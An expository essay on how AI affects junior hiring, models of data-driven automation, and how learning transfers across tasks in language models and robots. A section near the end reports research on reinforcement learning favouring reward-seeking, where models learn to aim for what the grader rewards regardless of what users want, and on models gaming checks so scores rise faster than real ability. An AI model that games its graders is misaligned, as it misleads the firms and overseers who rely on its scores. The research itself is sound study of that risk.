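Young people can't learn from a tool at work if no one hires them. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. They found no comparable gap for experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. Because the 19% figure is relative, rapid hiring in less exposed occupations would widen the gap even if employment in exposed occupations didn't fall.

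Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google attributed an earlier version of this finding to interest rates. Higher rates could have led firms to stop expanding, and firms that stop expanding usually hire fewer beginners. The timing gives this explanation some support. The Stanford research institute SIEPR notes that other researchers have found similar falls in the United States and Britain beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out only in November of that year, so AI can hardly have started a decline that began much earlier.

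But interest rates don't easily explain the whole pattern. In the November 2025 version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a 16% gap after accounting for shocks that affected a whole firm, and the results held when they left out technology firms. The falls were concentrated in occupations where AI replaces work rather than assisting with it. A firm short of money might still cut junior programmers before junior salespeople for reasons unrelated to AI, so this evidence makes the AI explanation more likely but doesn't prove it.

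Results from other studies differ. Of those Ide reviews, one found that firms adopting generative AI cut junior employment by 9% relative to other firms and left senior employment unchanged. Another found employment and wage gains for younger workers. A Danish study found that chatbots had spread widely and changed people's tasks but had little measurable effect on earnings.

Even if AI caused the whole 19% gap, the effect on future skill would depend on where the missing young workers went. Some may be learning equally useful things in other occupations, while others may have joined firms with weaker mentors. Employment totals don't distinguish between these cases.

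### If machines reach the senior work in time

A shortage of human skill slows growth only while firms need people for the remaining tasks. The harm from automating junior work therefore depends on how soon machines can do senior work too.

Suppose people in a profession spend five years as juniors and then twenty as seniors, with equal numbers in each year of the career. If firms stop hiring juniors today, the existing juniors can replace departing seniors for five years. After that, the number of seniors falls each year by 5% of the original total. The table shows how much senior work the profession loses before machines take over that work, in years of normal senior output.

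| Machines take over senior work after | Loss if firms hire no juniors | Loss if firms hire 19% fewer juniors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0 | 0 |
| 10 years | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 20 years | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 25 years | 10.0 | 1.9 |

If machines arrive within five years, training the missing juniors would have added nothing to senior output. A twenty-year wait reduces senior output by nine times as much as a ten-year wait, because the shortage is both longer and deeper. The table assumes that existing seniors keep their skills. If they lose them as quickly as the Polish doctors may have, the shortage begins much sooner.

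Human skill may also be most valuable shortly before firms stop needing it. In an example economy, people do a tenth of the tasks, all tasks matter equally, and the substitutability σ is 0.5. If machines do the other nine tenths only about as well as people, a 10% loss of human skill lowers output by about 1%. If machines can do their share in unlimited quantities, output is ten times higher, but the same loss lowers it by 10%. Once machines can do the last tenth too, the loss no longer affects output.

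The revised model by Afrouzi and colleagues leads to a similar conclusion. They compare the market with a hypothetical planner who accounts for everything workers learn. At intermediate technology prices, the planner automates less than firms do. When the technology is cheap enough, even the planner automates everything and lets workers' learning end. On this view, the market does worst when machines are good enough to replace juniors but firms still need experienced people.

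Machines can also lower the skill people need without taking over the senior work. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, estimate a model in which AI automates some tasks, makes people more productive at others and simplifies still others. Workers build up less skill because their tasks demand less, and this holds back growth. Average wages still rise by 28% in a scenario of moderate AI progress. Most of that gain depends on people using the technology, and it shrinks to 0.3% when the model includes the costs of adopting it.

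Firms have to decide whether to train juniors before they know when machines will be able to do senior work. If they keep training and machines can do that work sooner than expected, they will have paid for skills they don't need. If they stop and machines take longer than expected, they can't quickly undo the decision, because new juniors need years of practice and experienced people to learn from, many of whom will have retired by then.

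## When machines learn from the work they do

How soon machines can do senior work may depend on what they learn from the junior work they have already taken over. An AI system that handles insurance claims leaves a record of every claim, and its developers can use those records to train a better system. Firms then use the better system for more kinds of claim, which produces more records.

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, turn this loop into a model of a whole economy. Total output depends on the amounts of many different tasks, with substitutability σ, much as in Jones and Tonetti's formula. Each unit of a task adds a unit to the stock of data on that task, whether a person or a machine does it. A machine's productivity at task i is

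ψi = fi · Ai^η

Here Ai is the effective data for the task, including its own data and any useful data from other tasks. fi measures how well machines turn data into productivity at that task. The returns to data, η, are the same for every task and lie between 0 and 1. To become twice as productive, a machine needs four times as much data if η is 0.5 and 32 times as much if η is 0.2.

This is a learning curve for machines, with data in place of cumulative output. (*Data and the Aggregate Economy*, by Veldkamp and Chung, also compares data with learning by doing.) An η of 0.2 corresponds to a learning rate of 13%, and an η of 0.5 to 29%. People's productivity is constant in the model, so it leaves out both human learning and any skill that people lose when machines take over their tasks.

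A firm automates a task when the machine is cheaper per unit of work:

r/ψi ≤ w/ψL

where r is the rent for a machine, w is the wage and ψL is a person's productivity. The number of machines is fixed in the main version of the model, so rents can be high. A firm may therefore leave a task to people even though a machine could do it, because the machine earns more elsewhere.

### One turn of the loop

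An example economy has 100 tasks that are alike in every respect and share no data, and η is 0.5. People can do 10,000 units of work a year. There are 1,000 machines, and each task starts with 100 units of data, so each machine does 10 units a year and together they do 10,000. Buyers want the same amount of every task, which comes to 200 units each. People then do 50 of the tasks and machines do the other 50.

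A year later, each task has 300 units of data and a machine does 17.3 units. Total work rises to about 27,300 units, or 273 per task. People can do 10,000 units, which is enough for only 37 tasks.

| Year | Data per task | Work per machine | Output per task | Tasks that people do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10.0 | 200 | 50 |
| 2 | 300 | 17.3 | 273 | 37 |
| 3 | 573 | 23.9 | 339 | 29 |
| 4 | 913 | 30.2 | 402 | 25 |
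| 10 | 4,208 | 64.9 | 749 | 13 |

Machines get better at the tasks that people still do, because people's work produces data too. Farboodi and colleagues write that labour "trains its own replacement". Machines can learn from this work only if someone records it in a form they can use.

In this example, labour per unit of output falls in proportion to the share of tasks left to people, so the gains measured by cost aren't convex. Output growth slows over time, from 37% in the second year to 18% in the fourth.

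In the example, wages stay flat while output doubles, because an additional worker adds the same amount of work every year. When tasks differ, wages may rise at first. Better machines make the remaining human work more valuable, but people also crowd into fewer tasks, and in the long run the two effects cancel out unless tasks are very close substitutes.

### Why automation may stop partway

Tasks that start with more data might attract more machines, which would produce more data on those tasks. Whether their lead in data grows or shrinks depends on σ and η together.

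Suppose machines do two tasks and have 1% more data on the first. They are then about η% more productive at the first task, which makes it about η% cheaper, so buyers want about σ × η% more of it. If σ × η is below 1, the first task produces less than 1% more new data than the second, so its lead in data shrinks. If σ × η is above 1, the lead grows. The threshold is σ = 1/η, which is 2 when η is 0.5 and 5 when η is 0.2.

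Farboodi and colleagues prove that below the threshold, automation eventually reaches every task, whatever data each task starts with. If tasks are complements, those that machines do well become cheap, and the economy spends a smaller share of its income on them. Machine rents then fall relative to wages, so firms start to use machines for tasks that people have been doing, for which data have been accumulating all along. If σ lies between 1 and 1/η, firms use machines more for the tasks with more data, but diminishing returns keep their lead from growing indefinitely.

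The data on different tasks settle into a fixed ratio, although it can be very uneven. For two tasks, it is

(f1/f2)^(σ/(1 − ση))

Suppose machines use data twice as well at the first task and η is 0.2. With σ at 0.5, the first task ends up with about one and a half times as much data as the second. With σ at 4, it ends up with about a million times as much, and machines are 32 times as productive at it. Full automation is still certain in the long run, but the second task might wait a very long time. (The theorem also includes σ exactly equal to 1/η. The proof doesn't cover that case, and the formula for the ratio breaks down there.)

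Above the threshold, machines concentrate in the tasks with the most data, and automation stops partway if tasks differ enough in how well machines use data. For example, if f falls linearly from 1 for the best task to almost zero for the worst, with η = 0.2 and σ = 5.5, the theorem implies that machines never do more than about 31% of tasks unless they started with more. If they did start with more, their share can't rise.

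Partial automation can benefit workers. In this case wages grow without limit, because people keep a lasting share of tasks in an economy that continues to get richer. The share of tasks that machines do is therefore a poor guide to the size of the gains.

Estimates suggest that the economy as a whole is below the threshold. Since η is less than 1, the threshold is always above 1, and any economy whose tasks are complements falls below it. Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3. Most estimates of how easily capital replaces labour are between about 0.3 and 0.7, but Jones and Tonetti argue that σ must be lower than these estimates, which also reflect firms switching tasks from people to machines.

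They also point to the share of American business income that goes to computers and other information technology, which has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. If computing were a close substitute for everything else, firms would have responded to falling prices by spending a larger share of their money on it. Within a single industry, where customers can choose between very similar services, σ could be much higher.

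### How long the last tasks take

Full automation can still be extremely slow. Once machines do most of the work, each task's data grow in proportion to D^η, where D is the stock of data on it, because output depends on how productive the machines are. Solving that equation shows that D eventually grows in proportion to t^(1/(1−η)), where t is time. Machine productivity then grows as t^(η/(1−η)). People's share of tasks moves inversely with machine productivity, so it falls as

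t^(−η/(1−η))

Each halving of people's share takes 16 times as long as the previous one if η is 0.2 (an exponent of −0.25), but only twice as long if η is 0.5.

In the early years, inherited data matter more than new data. Farboodi and colleagues capture this with bounds on people's share that have roughly the form

share(t) = share(0) · (1 + t/τ)^(−η/(1−η))

where τ is about how long it takes for new data to matter as much as the inherited stock. Well before τ, people's share falls in nearly a straight line. The bounds apply from the beginning if the initial data are no more uneven than in the long run, and otherwise only after some time. The table assumes that τ is ten years.

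| Returns to data (η) | Time until people's share first halves | Time until it halves again |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 150 years | 2,400 years |
| 0.33 | 30 years | 120 years |
| 0.5 | 10 years | 20 years |
| 0.8 | 1.9 years | 2.3 years |

The model doesn't determine how long τ is. In one of the paper's simulations, automation seems to leap to about 95% and then level off when plotted over a very long period, but the start of the same path is nearly a straight line when magnified 100,000 times. The model therefore predicts that the tail is long compared with the start, but not whether the start takes five years or fifty.

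The same exponent, η, also determines how output grows. Yearly increases in output shrink if η is below 0.5, stay about the same at 0.5 and grow if η is higher. The percentage growth rate falls in every case, so with a fixed number of machines, learning from data can't by itself produce a growth rate that keeps rising.

Factory learning rates suggest a rough range for η. Most of the estimates for plants and products ranged from 4% to 20%, which corresponds to an η of about 0.06 to 0.32. Each halving takes about four times as long as the last at the top of that range and more than 50,000 times as long at the bottom, where automation would practically stop. But AI systems may learn at very different rates from factories, partly because developers can copy what one machine has learned to all the others.

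The loop can also be slow to begin. In a variant that Farboodi and colleagues mention, a machine can't do a task at all until it has a minimum amount of data:

ψi = max(0, fi · Ai^η − Ci)

The amount of data required is (Ci/fi)^(1/η), which rises steeply with difficulty when η is low. With η at 0.2 and fi at 1, a task with a Ci of 2 needs 32 units of data, and a task with a Ci of 3 needs 243. Two tasks that seem almost equally hard could therefore become automatable many years apart. Until a task can be automated, people have to produce all the data for it, either by doing the task or by preparing training examples.

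### When tasks share data

Data on one task may help with another, in the way that experience of billing software might help an AI system with accounting. In the model, the effective data for task i are a weighted sum of the data on all tasks:

Ai = ∫ W(i, j) · Dj dj

where W(i, j) measures how useful data on task j are for task i. Tasks might share data only with close neighbours, or mostly within one industry. Some tasks, such as mathematical reasoning, might help with nearly everything else.

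An economy is connected if data from any task can help with any other, directly or through a chain of tasks. Legal research might help with drafting contracts, drafting contracts with negotiating purchases, and negotiating purchases with planning deliveries. Legal research then helps with planning deliveries even if the two have nothing in common, because more output at each step produces more data for the next. The formal condition also limits the number of steps and requires that the chains aren't vanishingly weak.

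If the economy is connected, Farboodi and colleagues prove that automation eventually reaches every task for any value of σ. Sharing data limits how far a task can fall behind. Suppose a neglected task benefits from only 1% of the data on the leading task, and machines use data equally well at both. If η is 0.2, machines are at least about 40% as productive at the neglected task as at the leading one, because 0.01^0.2 is about 0.4. Their productivity at both tasks keeps rising while people's stays the same, so machines eventually become cheaper than people at every task.

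"Eventually" can mean after a very large increase in data, especially when tasks are close substitutes. For a given set of tasks that people do, the cost of using a machine relative to a person falls in proportion to machine productivity to the power −1/σ. If σ is 5.5, machines must become about 45 times as productive to halve that relative cost. With η at 0.2, this takes roughly 190 million times as much data.

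In the paper's simulations, when tasks are complements, the share of automated tasks rises in roughly a straight line against the logarithm of time, so the first ten years add about as much as the next ninety. Spreading the same total amount of sharing over more tasks barely changes this pattern, because data are already fairly balanced. Stronger sharing gives a one-time boost but doesn't change the later slope.

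That boost may matter more than it sounds. In the economy of 100 identical tasks, doubling the usefulness of all data makes effective data grow twice as fast, so every level of automation arrives in half the time or less. If people would otherwise do 13 of the tasks after ten years, they would reach that point within five. The effect looks smaller when measured by people's share at any given date, which the same doubling eventually lowers by only about 16% with η at 0.2.

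In the simulations where tasks are close substitutes (σ = 5.5), machines' share of tasks falls without sharing and rises with it. In this case, sharing across many tasks matters more than how strong the sharing is, because tasks that lack data gain most from access to tasks that have plenty.

The weighted sum assumes that data on one task can make up for a lack of data on another, which may be wrong for some tasks. A surgical robot may need data on both anatomy and handling instruments, and more anatomical images won't teach it how hard to pull a thread. In an extension where a task needs several kinds of data together, the scarcest kind can limit automation.

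### When one sector goes first

Automation could advance quickly in software while most of the economy still relies on people. Farboodi and colleagues model this with a core of tasks that have plenty of data and a periphery of tasks that have little. Data flow easily within the core but only weakly from the core to the periphery. At first, all the machines work in the core.

Firms begin to automate the periphery when machines there become productive enough to pay their rent. If a person's productivity is 1, the required level is

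(Lα / (K(1 − α)))^(1/σ) · ψC^((σ−1)/σ)

where L is the number of workers, K is the number of machines, α is the core's share of tasks and ψC is machine productivity in the core. The exponent on ψC is negative when σ is below 1 and positive when it is above 1. The table shows the required productivity when the core contains a fifth of all tasks and there are 40 workers for every machine.

| Machine productivity in the core | Required in the periphery, σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 5.5 |
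|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.0 | 10 | 14 | 18 |
| 40 | 2.5 | 10 | 20 | 31 |
| 80 | 1.3 | 10 | 28 | 55 |

If tasks are complements, extra software is worth little without more of everything else. A more productive core therefore lowers machine rents relative to wages, and firms in the periphery can afford machines that are only slightly better than people. If tasks are substitutes, buyers switch to whatever the core makes. Machines become more valuable there, and firms in the periphery have to outbid a core that can pay more for them.

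Farboodi and colleagues warn that stronger links within the core can delay automation in the rest of the economy, but in their formula the required productivity rises only if σ is above 1. With σ at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use, fast progress in software should bring forward automation elsewhere. The core also produces more data as it grows, and some of that data may be useful in the periphery regardless of σ.

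Weak links to the periphery are the more serious obstacle. Without data from the core, machines doing peripheral tasks learn only from people's work, which produces data at a steady rate. With η at 0.2, those machines need 32 times as much data to become twice as good. A small flow from the core can help considerably. If a peripheral task has 1,000 units of its own data and the core has a million units that are 1% as useful, effective data rise to 11,000 units and machines become about 60% more productive. The periphery could still be far behind, but this would save decades of waiting if the task's own data grew slowly.

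During these years, an economist would expect large gains everywhere after looking only at the core, or no gains after looking only at the periphery. Across the whole economy, automation might surge, pause and surge again without any sudden improvement in the machines.

### Why markets collect the wrong data

Arrow's incentive problem also arises for machines. In the model, every firm can freely use the data from every other firm's machines. Because the number of machines is fixed and all of them are always in use, the economy has too much machine work on some tasks and too little on others, rather than too little in total.

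Farboodi and colleagues compare the market with a planner who values future output. To keep the mathematics manageable, they model an economy with no workers and only two groups of tasks, which are identical except that one starts with more data.

Suppose one group has ten times as much data as the other, and η is 0.2. If σ is 0.5, the market gives 56% of machines to the group with less data, because its output is scarcer. The planner initially gives that group even more, which lowers output today but removes the bottleneck sooner. In one simulation, the planner later gives it fewer machines than the market does, because that group has caught up. If σ is 5.5, the market gives 89% of machines to the group with more data, and the planner gives that group even more. The market's allocation matches the planner's only when σ equals 1/η, which is 5 here.

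So the planner pushes further in the direction the market is already going, at least at first. If tasks are complements, as the evidence suggests, subsidizing the use of machines where data are scarce could speed up later gains in exchange for some loss now. A simulation that adds workers back in supports this when σ is 0.5, since automation advances faster under the planner. The result does not determine how large the subsidy should be, and a government would first have to know which tasks are short of useful data.

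Real firms also own much of their data and can sell it or keep it secret. A firm that owns the records of its machines' work might therefore put machines on a task partly to collect data. But if it keeps the data to itself, other firms have to collect their own.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The next table shows roughly how sensitive the results for the economy of 100 tasks are to the assumptions. Each row changes one assumption and keeps the others the same.

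| Change | Tasks that people do in year 4 | Tasks that people do in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | Approaches 0 |
| The number of machines doubles every year | 3 | Approaches 0 |
| Ten equal firms each use only their own data | 58 | Approaches 0 |
| A tenth of the data go out of date each year | 26 | 8 |
| Half of the data go out of date each year | 31 | 27 |
| A machine can never do more than 30 units a year | 25 | 25 |

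The fixed number of machines is the least realistic assumption. If η were 0.2, having ten times as many machines would reduce people's share of tasks about as much as having 100,000 times as much data. Farboodi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train leading AI models has grown four to five times a year. They suggest that a fixed stock might describe a period when supply chains can't deliver more computing power. When they allow investment in more machines, growth becomes explosive. The slow tail is thus a result about learning from data alone and shouldn't be used as a forecast for AI.

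Keeping data private affects the early years most. In the example, splitting the data among ten firms makes each firm's machines learn as if everything happened ten times more slowly. Full automation eventually comes, but people still do more than half of the tasks in year 4. Some data are public and some are secret, so real economies presumably fall between the first and third rows of the table.

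If data go out of date, automation can stop permanently, even if tasks are complements. This is because the stock of data levels off, as a factory's experience does when know-how is lost. Farboodi and Veldkamp (2019), in *A Growth Model of the Data Economy*, treated data as information that reduces uncertainty, and in their later work old data lose value because conditions change. The 2026 model instead assumes that a machine that has learned a task can always do it. That is reasonable for recognising a broken bone, but less so for writing software with tools that change every year.

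A new task has no data of its own, and people may be better at it for a while because they need fewer examples. If new tasks appear quickly and share little with old ones, people could keep moving to new work while producing the data later used to automate it. If new tasks appear slowly or resemble old ones, machines may be able to do them almost at once. Farboodi and colleagues discuss both possibilities but do not work out which is more likely.

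### From prediction error to useful work

The formula for machine productivity is based on the observation that a machine learning model's prediction error tends to fall as a power of the amount of training data. Farboodi and colleagues assume that productivity at a task is one divided by this error, perhaps raised to some power, and they call this a substantial assumption.

The unknown power strongly affects how quickly people's share falls. Suppose error is proportional to data raised to the power −0.3. If productivity is one divided by the error, η is 0.3, and each halving of people's share takes about five times as long as the last. If productivity is one divided by the square of the error, η is 0.6, and each halving takes about 1.6 times as long as the last.

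Another study gives reason to doubt that η is the same for all tasks. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) adapted an image-recognition model to new tasks in 80 settings, varying model size, the amount of data and the number of categories the model had to tell apart. Their fitted formula splits the error into parts that depend on data, training time and model size. They estimate that doubling the number of images per category reduces the data-dependent part by the following amounts.

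| Number of categories | Reduction from doubling the data |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 20% |
| 500 | 27% |

Additional data helped the model far more when it had to distinguish many categories. Li and colleagues reviewed several hundred real visual tasks and found that most have fewer than ten categories, so the returns to more data may be low for much of this work. But the model had already learned from a large set of images and may have had little left to learn about simple distinctions. If so, returns would be low because the model already made these distinctions well, and that would hardly hinder automation.

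If η differs between tasks, the single threshold at 1/η no longer applies to the whole economy. Tasks with high returns to data could keep pulling ahead of the rest even when σ is fairly low. Full automation might still follow, because Farboodi and colleagues' result for complements requires only that machine productivity grows without limit as data grow. Its speed would be harder to predict, and the tasks with the lowest returns would probably determine how long the last stage takes.

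Li and colleagues also connect error to labour in another way. They measure how much uncertainty a worker has to resolve, and assume that the work takes time in proportion. The share of labour that AI saves is

(Htask − HAI) / (Htask − Hreq)

where Htask is the uncertainty before anyone starts, HAI is what remains after the AI system has made its prediction, and Hreq is what remains when a person does the task to the usual standard.

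Sorting photographs into eight equally common groups, for example, resolves as much uncertainty as answering three yes-or-no questions. If people normally leave 0.2 of a question unresolved, they resolve 2.8. An AI system that leaves 1 unresolved resolves 2, which saves 2/2.8, or 71%, of the labour. If it leaves 0.5, it saves 89%. Once it leaves only 0.2, it saves all of the labour, and more data can't save any more.

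In this account, a finite amount of data is enough to fully automate a task. In the other model, machines keep getting more productive forever, but people may keep the task for a long time because machines are scarce. The evidence for a link between uncertainty and working time comes largely from experiments on reading and simple choices, in which people take longer when there are more possibilities. It is much less clear whether this link applies to checking a legal contract.

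The two papers also treat the cost of data differently, which helps explain their different conclusions. Farboodi and colleagues treat data as a free by-product of work, whereas Li and colleagues assume that a firm pays for training data and computing power, and that each improvement in accuracy costs more than the last. Firms therefore often automate only part of the work and leave the hardest cases to people. Li and colleagues estimate that, at the level of individual firms, automation would be cost-effective for tasks that account for only about 11% of the wages paid for visual tasks. The share rises sharply if one provider develops a system and sells it to many firms.

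Nobody has yet measured η across the tasks of a real economy, or how much data on each task help with the others. The paper's simulations rely on assumptions for both, with η set to 0.2. Measuring them would show how slowly the last tasks become automatable when each depends on its own data, and which tasks can't be automated without data of their own.

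## How far AI systems carry learning from one task to another

Experiments on AI training give a rough idea of the extent to which data from one task help with another. Learning can carry over in two ways. A developer can train a general model once on a huge range of text, code and images, so that it starts almost any task with some ability. Or further training on one task can also improve a model's performance on another, an effect researchers call transfer.

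The timing of productivity gains depends on whether they come from a better general AI model or from learning that transfers between tasks. A better general model can bring gains in many tasks at once, including tasks that nobody has automated before. When learning transfers between tasks, as in Farboodi and colleagues' model, automating one task means the next can be automated sooner.

### From mathematics to other subjects

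Many of these experiments start with mathematics, because software can check the answers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each problem several times, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kind of attempt that succeeded. The main alternative is imitation, in which the model learns to reproduce solutions that a stronger model wrote.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on 48,000 mathematics problems. They tested both models before and after this training on 18 benchmarks, 14 of them outside mathematics. The table shows some of the scores, in per cent.

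| Benchmark | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
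| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Outside mathematics, Qwen improved on eight of the 14 benchmarks and Gemma on four. On eight of the 14, one improved and the other got worse, even though both had trained on the same problems. In Farboodi and colleagues' model, how much one task's data help with another depends only on the two tasks. These results suggest that it also depends on what the AI system could already do.

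Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions, whereas this version of Qwen had only had general training, so Qwen may have had more unused ability for further training to bring out. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) offers a similar explanation for its results in six fields. Mathematics, programming and science benefited from training in other fields, while logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables improved mainly when the model trained on them directly. The paper suggests this is because the model had learned a lot about the first three fields during its general training.

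If that's right, some apparent transfer between tasks is a delayed benefit of general training. This kind of transfer would also run out, because a model can only start using a dormant ability once. A firm that automated accounting and then saw its AI system improve at programming couldn't count on a similar improvement from automating the next task.

### What the scores measure

An earlier experiment with the same Qwen model and the same collection of problems had more encouraging results. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics raised average scores in every group of tests, while imitation learning worsened performance on tests that need little reasoning.

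| Group of tests | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tests that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

They also checked more than 20 published models. Most of those that did well in mathematics had not carried their gains over to other fields, and models trained with reinforcement learning transferred more than those trained by imitation.

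Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the average percentage gain on other tests by the average percentage gain in mathematics. For reinforcement learning, this ratio is about 80% for other reasoning tests, but it falls to about 15% without the planning benchmark, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4.

The rise in the planning score from 10.7 probably overstates how much the model's planning improved. Cheng and colleagues measured the same untrained model at 54.3 on a benchmark of the same name. The two teams most likely asked the questions or scored the answers differently, so much of the rise may have come from the model learning to answer in the expected form.

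For the same reason, a model can appear to have forgotten what it still knows. After imitation training, both models in Cheng and colleagues' experiment scored zero on a test of spotting made-up information, where guessing yes or no should get about half of the answers right. A model that had only lost some knowledge would score above zero. The researchers scored two other benchmarks by the probability each model assigned to the possible answers, so the models didn't need to write anything. Qwen's score barely changed on one (36.1 to 36.4) and rose on the other (50.0 to 66.7). Gemma lost about five points on one and nine on the other, so some of its forgetting was probably real.

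This difference matters to firms because fixing the form of an answer is usually cheaper than restoring a lost skill. The two experiments also produced conflicting results on reinforcement learning. Huan and colleagues found that it slightly improved how well Qwen followed instructions, while Cheng and colleagues found a fall of almost seven points. The details of training seem to matter a good deal. In *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026), changing how a smaller Qwen model was rewarded in mathematics raised its scores on two tests of general knowledge and reasoning by more than two points each.

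### Why practice at one task can harm another

Cheng and colleagues explain transfer and forgetting by splitting a solution into two steps. The model first picks a strategy, such as working through every case or deriving a formula, and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning changes how often the model picks each strategy, and this change carries over to problems that resemble the training problems.

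In their simplified model, long training leaves only the strategies that succeeded most widely on similar training problems. Call this set S, and let M be the set of strategies that work on the new problem. If p is the probability that the original model would pick a strategy from a given set, the chance of picking one that works becomes

p(S and M) / p(S)

where "S and M" means the strategies that belong to both sets.

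Suppose a model is given a new problem and picks strategies A, B, C and D with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Only B and D work, so its chance of success is 40%. If training narrows its choices to B and C, with their relative odds unchanged, the chance rises to 30/50, or 60%. If only A and B remain, the chance is 30/70, or about 43%. If only A and C remain, the chance is zero, even though the model has not lost the ability to carry out B or D.

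The change in Qwen's solutions fits this account. Cheng and colleagues collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions, before and after training on mathematics. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but about 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy missing from the original 16. On one programming question, the original model always compared pairs of items directly, but after training it used a faster search in 11 of its 16 answers. The faster search may not be a new skill, because 16 attempts can easily miss a strategy that a model uses once in a hundred.

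Learning one task may help an AI system with another because the same strategies work on both, even if their subjects differ. When tasks look alike but need different strategies, learning one can worsen performance on the other. For example, a system that has learned to settle insurance claims quickly might also rush fraud investigations, where it needs to keep looking for evidence.

### Training on many tasks at once

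Mixing tasks seems to reduce this problem. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's 48,000 mathematics problems and trained for the same number of steps, the new model beat the mathematics-only version on 15 of the 18 benchmarks. It scored 46.2% on the 2024 competition problems, compared with 33.1%, even though it had probably practised mathematics slightly less. The researchers trained only one model on each mixture, so chance may explain part of the difference. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* also found that training on an even mixture of its six fields improved general reasoning, with little sign that the fields interfered with one another.

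Comparing mathematics alone with the mixture gives a rough measure of how far mathematics can replace practice at programming, and the result varies by benchmark. On LiveCodeBench, mathematics alone raised Qwen's score by 5.9 points and the mixture raised it by 7.3, so mathematics alone gave about 80% of the mixture's gain. On CodeContests, another programming benchmark, the gains were 2.6 and 9.2 points, so mathematics alone gave about 28%.

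Training on varied tasks may help because it favours strategies that work on all of them. Suppose a developer can run 10,000 practice attempts, split evenly among the tasks. A trick that works on only one task can be practised in 1,000 attempts if there are ten tasks, but in only ten if there are 1,000. A strategy that works on every task can be practised in up to 10,000 attempts in both cases.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. These include checking one's work, and working out what the grader rewards and aiming for that, whether or not the user wanted it.

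An earlier toy model in *Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows how this second strategy could win. A model's average reward on a task is

p · s + (1 − p) · l

where p is how often it reasons about the reward, s is its average reward when it does, and l is its average reward when it relies on skills specific to the task. If reasoning about rewards carries over between tasks and the specific skills don't, p can rise from a tiny starting value once there are enough different tasks. The smaller the starting value, the more tasks it takes.

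A trait can spread without helping. Suppose a model adds a cheerful remark to half of its answers, and those answers succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 40% of the time, because the model happens to use a better method in the cheerful ones. If training reproduces answers in proportion to their success, the share with cheerful remarks rises to 60%. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found a similar pattern inside a model learning school mathematics, where internal features became more or less common depending on whether they went with correct answers at the start.

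It is less clear how often reward-seeking happens in practice. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that versions of o3 from later in training sided more with what they believed their grader wanted. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate this with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Desirable traits can carry over as well. OpenAI reports evidence that training on honesty, openness to correction and similar traits in realistic conversations can improve behaviour more broadly.

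The risk for productivity is that a model may carry skill at passing checks from one task to others. Its scores would then rise on many tasks at once, and firms might automate those tasks before anyone noticed that the work itself had improved less than the scores.

### What carries over to robots

Robots have often needed separate training data for each task. An interviewee in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* describes the usual method, in which a person steers a robot through a task hundreds of times and developers train a model on the recordings. If every task required this, automation of physical work would spread slowly.

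General language models may offer a way around it. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested them on ten household and industrial tasks with a simulated humanoid robot. Each model practised a task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

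The results were very uneven. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart, and every model could walk the robot to a goal. On the other six tasks, Astra succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts. All the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Working out a sum or a melody is a large part of some of these tasks, but being able to do that doesn't help a model pick up a shirt.

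Tests on real robots show a similar weakness but very rapid progress. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that the robotics company XDOF ran each of 16 tasks 30 times on two-armed robots. GPT-6.2 Astra's average success rate was 41.2%, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months before. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in 143 attempts.

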